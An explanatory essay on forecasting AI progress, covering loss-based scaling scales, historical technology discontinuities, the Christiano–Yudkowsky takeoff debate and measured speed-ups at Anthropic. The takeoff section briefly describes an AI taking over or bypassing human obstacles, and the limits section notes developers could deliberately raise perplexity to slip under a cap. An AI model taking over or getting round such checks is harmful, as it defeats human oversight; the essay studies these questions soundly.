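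In February 2026, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the time, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Using earlier models, they fitted an S-shaped curve near the top of the scores at each level of compute, rather than through the middle, so that badly trained models would not drag it down. They then checked the curve against later models.

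For most tasks, the best score at a given level of pretraining compute stayed about the same as for earlier models. In mathematical reasoning, it kept rising each year. The forecast therefore failed in a subject well suited to reinforcement learning, where developers had found a new way to improve models.

### OpenAI's perplexity scale

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed going back to judging progress by the loss itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler, less interpretable process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Predicting data and compressing it are the same task, because a good predictor can give likely text a short code. If Pachocki is right, the best guide to progress is how well a model predicts before any later training.

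Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements to support the proposal, while acknowledging that they help competitors. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* as the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki notes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8 and groundbreaking mathematics near 0.76, and he expects more at 0.68 to 0.70.

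How large these seemingly tiny differences are depends on the unit. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 plotted loss on its codebase in bits, which use logarithms to base 2. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the new chart as using natural logarithms, so its unit would be nats. If so, lowering log-perplexity by *d* makes a typical passage of *n* tokens e^(*nd*) times more probable. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 would make a typical 100-token passage e^23, or about 10 billion, times more probable.

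| Log-perplexity | Model or ability at that level | Typical probability of the correct token | Probability of 100 tokens, relative to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 3,000 times |
| 0.80 | Transformative maths and cyber abilities below this | 45% | 180 million times |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking mathematics | 47% | 10 billion times |
| 0.69 | Further advances expected around here | 50% | 10 trillion times |

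The typical probability is a geometric mean. The model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical probability per token only about 26% higher than GPT-3.5's, and the large numbers come from compounding that advantage over 100 tokens. In compression, the fall in loss saves about 33 bits per 100 tokens, reducing the total from 143 to 110. If the chart's losses were in bits rather than nats, the same numerical fall would raise the probability of a 100-token passage by a factor of 2^23, or about 8 million.

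The multiplication suggests one reason why a small change in loss might matter a great deal. A long program or proof requires many correct tokens in a row, so the earlier arithmetic of steps applies. But the probability of reproducing particular code is a poor measure of programming skill, since a good programmer could solve the same problem in many other ways. Much of the gain could come from predicting variable names and the habits of OpenAI's engineers. The factor of 10 billion shows that the fall in loss is large, but not how much of it is useful.

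Pachocki wants developers to use the scale for safety. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which companies would hold themselves to shared limits, set partly by loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit is also a forecast, because it assumes that a developer can tell from the loss when a model is about to become dangerous.

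### Problems with the measurement

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it. One concern is that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, calls an artefact possible but doubtful, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

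*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the concern that code is a misleading test in general. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected his results. This doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI, because its data come from a single private codebase, and individual datasets in Ivanov's collection did not always agree so well.

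A more basic problem is that log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the text. If two models have the same total surprise on a piece of code, 225 nats, but one tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00, although they predict the code equally well. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart.

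OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase says the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually makes tokens fewer and longer, which makes the loss look worse. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide some of the progress made after GPT-4, but it would not by itself produce the later fall.

Researchers can correct for differences between tokenizers by dividing the total surprise by a quantity that is the same for every model, such as the number of characters. Taylor and McCoy propose one such normalization in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, and Ivanov uses another measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. The correction works only when all the models are tested on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use private data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

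OpenAI's chart also has dates on its horizontal axis, where Raschka would have preferred training compute. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can fit a scaling law to the results. Cotra and colleagues estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one. A forecast of when the next abilities will arrive therefore depends almost entirely on whether the recent rate lasts.

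### What the loss leaves out

A more serious objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main point in a December 2026 reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but argues that loss alone is not enough to base a limit on.

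His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures, which combine the models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
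| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

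Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A lower bound might be enough for a developer planning a product, but a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability needs an upper bound. The longer record also supports Kaplan's conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on Pachocki's chart, although almost three years separate them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

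Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress the loss misses. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a linear formula:

capability score = *a* − *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly improvement in models whose base has the same perplexity, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models as a group had improved (interval 35% to 75%). If that share also holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not hold, especially once a cap has left later training and extra computation at the time of use as the only ways to improve.

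The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but the sample is only 19 models. All of them are reasoning models, so it leaves out the move from ordinary models to reasoning models. That move added 22 points at constant loss in the 11 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), a rate of 24 points a year. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's version of the index may not match the one Ivanov used. Still, it suggests that 52% describes a period of refining a known method, and that discovering a new one could raise capability much faster with no change in loss.

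An error in the other direction is possible because open developers can learn from stronger closed models, for example by training on their answers. Some of the improvement that Ivanov measured at fixed perplexity may have come from this, and the leading companies would have no stronger models to learn from.

A limit would also change how companies behave. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also make a model's perplexity worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but could have any level of ability. The past relation between loss and ability was observed when nobody had a reason to keep the loss high.

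### A number and its meaning

The decision theorist and AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made an objection that would stand even if developers solved all the problems of measurement and added a term for later training. In a response to Pachocki's chart, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, he said that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis. OpenAI labelled the levels after its models had reached them.

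Gwern Branwen had made the same argument in 2021, during an online discussion of whether GPT-3 had been a break from the trend. Another participant had plotted language models' results on Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. Branwen replied that one could not tell from the scores why a model at 0.80 bits per character was useful while one at 0.90 was largely useless. He imagined asking the owner of such a graph at what score a model could hack computers, when it would learn from examples in its prompt and what ability would come next. The owner could extend the line but could not answer any of these questions. Branwen suspected that the smooth curve averaged hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, much as in the later quantization model.

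The other side had two replies. The first was that researchers do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks. An earlier Google paper on a chatbot had found an almost straight-line relation between perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged the chatbot's answers to be. The second was that failing to predict something counts against a theory only if its supporters had predicted something else. This is fair to people who had merely expected the trend to continue, but it does little for someone who needs a forecast, because they still can't use the theory to predict hacking.

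Later evidence has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. OpenAI's coding forecast and Snell and colleagues' work show that researchers can sometimes predict a score on a known test, over a limited range, before the model exists. Du and colleagues found a loss threshold for MMLU, which suggests that such thresholds can be real, but they located it by training models past it. Pachocki's levels of 0.8 and 0.76 are weaker evidence because they come from one company's sequence of models, whose later training, tools and computing budgets changed along with the loss. The same abilities might have appeared at a loss of 0.85 with better reinforcement learning, or at 0.70 without it.

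The labels are also much vaguer than a benchmark. Whether a model can do "groundbreaking mathematics" depends on which problems people give it, how long they let it work and what mathematicians consider important. Even a precise score needs interpretation. OpenAI could predict the share of short programming exercises that GPT-4 would solve, but its formula did not predict how many programmers would start to rely on the model or what an attacker might do with the same skill.

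Unlike the other labels, Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 comes before the event. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A wide range of outcomes would fit this expectation. OpenAI could make it testable by recording a prediction in advance, as it did for GPT-4, that specifies which tasks a model at 0.69 should complete, how often, and with how much reinforcement learning.

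## How often technologies jump ahead of trend

A forecaster who can't tell which ability will appear next can still ask how often technologies in general have run far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to answer this from history in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). By 2020 the project had covered pyramids, ships, explosives and chess programs. The group wanted a base rate, meaning the chance of a sudden jump before considering anything specific to AI.

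### Counting the years gained

The researchers start with an invention that someone suspects of causing a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They pick something measurable, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, collect historical figures and decide how fast progress had been. For each new figure, they work out how many years of progress at the old rate it represents and subtract the years that actually passed. The remainder is the size of the discontinuity.

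Suppose a metric rose from 20 in 1980 to 60 in 2000, or 2 units a year, and the next record, in 2005, was 100. On that trend, the metric would have reached 70 in 2005, so the record was 30 units above trend. The trend would not have reached 100 until 2020, so the record came 15 years early.

Fitting exponential growth to the same two early points gives a different answer. A metric that triples in 20 years grows by 5.6% a year. It would have reached 79 by 2005 and 100 in 2009, which makes the record only about four years early. More data from before 2000 might show which curve is right, but in 1990 the two differ by only 5 units, and historical data are often less accurate than that.

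AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more than 100. A jump is robust if the researchers judge that it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. This judgment is subjective, but it is necessary because noisy or incomplete records will show some large jumps by chance.

Measuring in years also makes discontinuities larger when the trend is slow. If the metric had been rising by 0.2 units a year, a record 30 units above trend would be 150 years early. AI benchmarks have the opposite problem. If scores on a benchmark rise by 10 points a year, they go from 0 to 100 in a decade, so no result can be more than ten years early.

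### The largest jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends (38 in the post's own summary).

| Kind of jump | Events |
|---|---|
| Large and robust (over 100 years) | 10 |
| Moderate and robust (10 to 100 years) | 5 |
| Smaller, or measured against an unclear trend | 48 |

The ten large events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

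Nuclear weapons are the most famous example of a jump ahead of trend. The best explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. Extending a straight line through those round figures would make them 3 million years early. Assuming exponential growth, with one doubling every 500 years, makes them about 5,600 years early, which is much closer to AI Impacts' figure of roughly 7,000. Grace lists several possible causes. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass, so there is no weak version to build first. The United States also spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on the project. But nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to destroy things,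 so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

The *Great Eastern* required no comparable discovery. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good idea. The ship was a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. Like GPT-3, it was a much larger version of an existing technology, though GPT-3 was more successful commercially.

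AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola failed to predict later ship sizes, since by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

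Some jumps happen when a technology crosses a threshold that had kept earlier progress from counting. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could fly at 30 miles an hour in 1903, which would have put it only six years ahead of the trend in liner speeds if it had been able to cross. Aircraft got faster over the next 16 years without affecting the record, because none had the range to cross. Once one did, the record reflected all of that improvement at once. Exact-match scores on arithmetic jump for much the same reason, because an answer gets no credit unless every digit is right.

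The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to reach the other side of the Atlantic. The previous record for carrying a military payload across was 288 knots, so the first missile that could make the trip had to beat the record by a factor of more than 20. The Soviet Union tested one in 1957, about 500 years ahead of the old trend. A forecaster who looked only at aircraft would have been surprised, but Grace points out that someone who had watched rocket speeds climbing faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.

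The accepted theory of superconductors made the forecast of their progress worse. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists took the theory developed in 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related one passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of trend. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41, so this was a trend break as well as a jump.

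Grace counted 15 trends whose pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards, rather than progress at the old rate from a higher level.

Jumps were also much more common in metrics of product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These metrics averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, counting the less certain ones, while all others averaged 0.7. A feature can jump when someone sacrifices everything else for it, as the Germans did with the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Jumps are harder to achieve in metrics that take costs and drawbacks into account.

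Neither of the two AI trends showed a jump of ten years or more. Computer chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend on ImageNet, the image-recognition contest it won in 2012. The chess result is informative, but the ImageNet result is much less so because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. AlexNet also changed how the field worked, an effect that error rates don't measure.

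### From a list of jumps to a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that a technology picked at random has one, because it looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps and even offered bounties for suggestions. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten large events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. However, the figure could be too low, because the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps outside the periods they covered.

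The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to about 10%.

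He also estimated how long the big jumps took to arrive. The average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This implies roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has a jump at all. Multiplying by the 10% chance that a technology has one gives 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing else about. AI Impacts also found 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, but the agreement is partly luck, because some of its trends include thousands of years in which very little happened.

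Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. But he also thought AI Impacts' test for robustness excluded real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, only because the data were poor. Both projects seem consistent with a true figure between 5% and 25%.

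For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, with about a 2% chance of it arriving each year if there is going to be one. That gives a 5% to 6% chance over a decade, compared with his estimate of 1% for a typical technology. He admitted that he had not derived the adjustment in a principled way. Most of the disagreement about AI is over how large this adjustment should be.

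### Reasons to treat AI differently

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) complained that years of argument about a sudden AI takeover had changed few minds, and began a written collection of reasons to expect a jump in progress on the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews these reasons and finds none strong enough to raise the chance of a jump much above the base rate, though it calls the question open.

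AI Impacts argues that large jumps are rare even though people have discovered many simple things. It is responding to the argument that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so that whoever finds it will make enormous progress at once. To accept that argument, AI Impacts would want evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Another argument for expecting a jump, that a developer who has built one AGI can quickly copy it onto a great many computers, seems to fail if the previous AI was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump more important, but it can't turn a small improvement into a large one. All software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines overnight, and nothing dramatic happens, because those machines already had a slightly worse one.

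A subtler argument for expecting a jump is that new kinds of things sometimes start at a high level on some measure. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that size from smaller aeroplanes. The first AGI might likewise start with a high level of some ability. AI Impacts answers that if the ability matters, it should also affect some broader measure that people were already improving, such as how well a company turns resources into profit. A jump in that measure would be an ordinary discontinuity, and those are rare. AI Impacts also rejects the argument that AI improving AI would cause a jump, because feedback loops are common and very few of them run away.

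All these replies depend on a low base rate, and estimates of that rate later rose. The analysis cites about five confirmed discontinuities of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, and calls the base rate for large ones extremely low. Two years later, Grace had found ten robust discontinuities of more than a century's progress, and wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". With a higher base rate, the same arguments for a jump in AI made one more likely.

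### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In a February 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect smooth progress. If something is obviously valuable, he argued, many people will work on it and make the easy improvements as soon as they become possible. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse and almost as useful AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He thought history strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

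Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate. AI Impacts presents this definition alongside an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Bostrom would call much of what Christiano calls slow moderate.

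World output is also an indirect measure of AI. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then grows from two to four times human output in a year. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1% as much as people, so the total has roughly doubled over those four years and the takeoff barely counts as slow.

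Now suppose AI output grows tenfold every year. The first year in which total output doubles begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and total output comes nowhere near doubling in the four years before that. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output grew along a smooth exponential, because the definition depends on how fast AI output grows relative to the economy.

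### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the essay in September 2021, and the two men debated at length in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that one can nearly always find a precursor to an invention, but said that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect.

His main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans share most of their brain design, and the last changes took very little time by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees have made no progress towards it. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and those brains could also build nuclear reactors. So at least some small changes in a mind's design greatly change what it can do.

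Christiano had anticipated the example, arguing that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science. Companies do try to make AI useful, so they should find and sell the intermediate versions that evolution skipped. The finding that jumps are more common in product features than in other metrics fits this reasoning, since most features are not the main thing people are trying to improve. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing discoveries.

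Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it showed that such a change in design exists, and that AI developers might come across one too. This is a fair argument that such a change is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely one is, because human evolution is a single case and the two men disagreed about its cause. Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size, while Yudkowsky thought better brain design had made larger brains worth having.

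Yudkowsky also argued that a smoothly changing input can produce sharply different results on either side of a threshold. In a nuclear pile like Fermi's, each generation of neutrons might be 0.999 or 1.001 times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, the pile would have about 1/22,000 of its original neutrons in the first case and 22,000 times as many in the second. The comparison doesn't establish that AI has such a threshold, which is the point in dispute.

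A weakness of Christiano's argument is that it depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Many people were working on transport in 1903, but very few on powered aircraft. If the decisive approach to AI is one that few people work on, the many people working on other approaches won't make its progress smoother. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it catches up. That would give some years of warning.

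Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted progress in Go differently. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo rating scale. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, a rate at which that improvement would have taken 16 years. It took about five, so AlphaZero arrived 11 years early. Christiano first thought the lead was about five years, but settled on ten after allowing somewhat for extra hardware and inflated ratings. He attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field of hobbyists and small teams, which could not happen in an industry already spending huge sums. Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a measure afterwards that makes a shock look predictable.

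### Where the two views agree

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that Christiano expects a continuous ramp-up, in which the world already looks "pretty crazy" before AGI arrives, while Yudkowsky expects a sudden phase change.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Probably doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Stays near its normal growth until an AI takes over |
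| Investment beforehand | Trillions of dollars, in the technology that turns out to matter | Possibly large, but perhaps in the wrong place |
| Weaker versions of the decisive system | Arrive years earlier and are nearly as useful | May come only hours or months earlier, or be of little use |
| Loss curves and benchmarks | Mostly smooth | May well be smooth |

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect little effect on output. Researchers could design a Covid vaccine in about a day, but getting approval and making enough doses took far longer. He expected the same obstacles to keep useful AI out of housing, medicine and transport until an AI was powerful enough to bypass them. Christiano replied that early growth would come from chips, factories and data centres, where regulation matters less.

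The two views are hard to tell apart in the years before any takeoff. Both men expected coding tools to improve, and neither would have been surprised by smooth loss curves. They also agreed that an AI able to transform itself within two hours would come after one that needed two years, but disagreed about whether the gap between those two systems would be longer than two years. Because their predictions for the years before takeoff were so similar, they struggled to find something to bet on and eventually made a wager about the mathematical olympiad.

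Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions overlap, so a smooth record is limited evidence for one view over the other. Suppose Christiano's view gives a 90% chance of ten smooth years and Yudkowsky's gives 60%. After seeing ten smooth years, someone who started out undecided should move only from 50% to 60% confidence in Christiano's view. Christiano himself still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

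## The speed-ups of 2024 to 2026 and the dispute over their causes

On most of the scales that analysts use, AI progress stayed close to its trend for years and then moved onto a steeper one in 2024. In 2026 METR measured a further speed-up at Anthropic. The dispute is over whether the second speed-up came from AI doing AI research or from a change in training that other companies had made earlier.

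### How the scales work

Most benchmarks stay useful for only a short time because they can't separate models that score near 0% or near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* and address it by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes such a scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

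Epoch spells out the mathematics for a similar index that covers only maths. A model with ability θ gets a question of difficulty *b* right with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A program then searches for the values that best match all the recorded results at once. Suppose *a* is 1. On questions of difficulty 0, a model of ability 4 scores 98.2% and a model of ability 6 scores 99.8%, a difference that most tests are too small to detect. On questions of difficulty 5, the same two models score 27% and 73%. As long as enough models have taken both tests, the formula can place all of them on one scale.

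The ECI's scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Gaining twice as many points a year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that useful ability is growing twice as fast. The forum writer dprkay adds in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that the index may be biased towards showing straight-line trends, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

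METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes people. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks each model completes. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the organisation's first update of 2026, puts the newer rate at about 10 times a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

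Some proportional increases in the length of task a model can complete are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and a model family will seem to speed up as it passes through the 2-to-30-minute range.

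The horizon also becomes less precise once models can do nearly every task in the set. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

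The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic axis but does not change its slope. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but this bias remains untested.

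### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speed-up in four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the maths index, and an index built from WeirdML. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line. The fastest was a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which reaches infinity at the date *t*₀ and which Epoch calls a "singularity" model. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the results up to a given date and measured its error on later results, mainly those from the following six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process. Testing predictions this way is much better than measuring how closely a curve fits past results, because a flexible curve can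 always fit the past well by bending around the noise but will usually predict badly.

Three of the four metrics had accelerated. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. But on any one metric, several curves that keep accelerating also fit well. Epoch therefore had good evidence of a speed-up but much weaker evidence about its shape. Forecasts depend heavily on that shape, because two straight lines imply a single change that is now over, while a hyperbola implies that the pace will keep rising.

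WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's restrictions make it unlike the tasks companies use in reinforcement learning, and warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The other three metrics lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the speed-up may be confined to that kind of work.

The test also can't isolate which feature of reasoning models mattered. Within a few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, use more computation for each answer and have models write out their reasoning. Nobody outside the companies can repeat that year's development with one of these changes removed.

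Epoch AI updated the ECI result with data from 1 September 2026. Among models that set a record on release, it found that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the line for the others, a gap of about nine months of progress at the old rate. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, when the old trend would have reached only about 144, so it was nearly three years ahead. That lead is too small to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which starts at ten years, but it grows by more than a year every year.

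### METR's team inside Anthropic

The evidence for a further speed-up comes mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

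METR's published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

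When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's estimate of the cause is much less certain than its measurement of the pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without it. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, AI added 0.24. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

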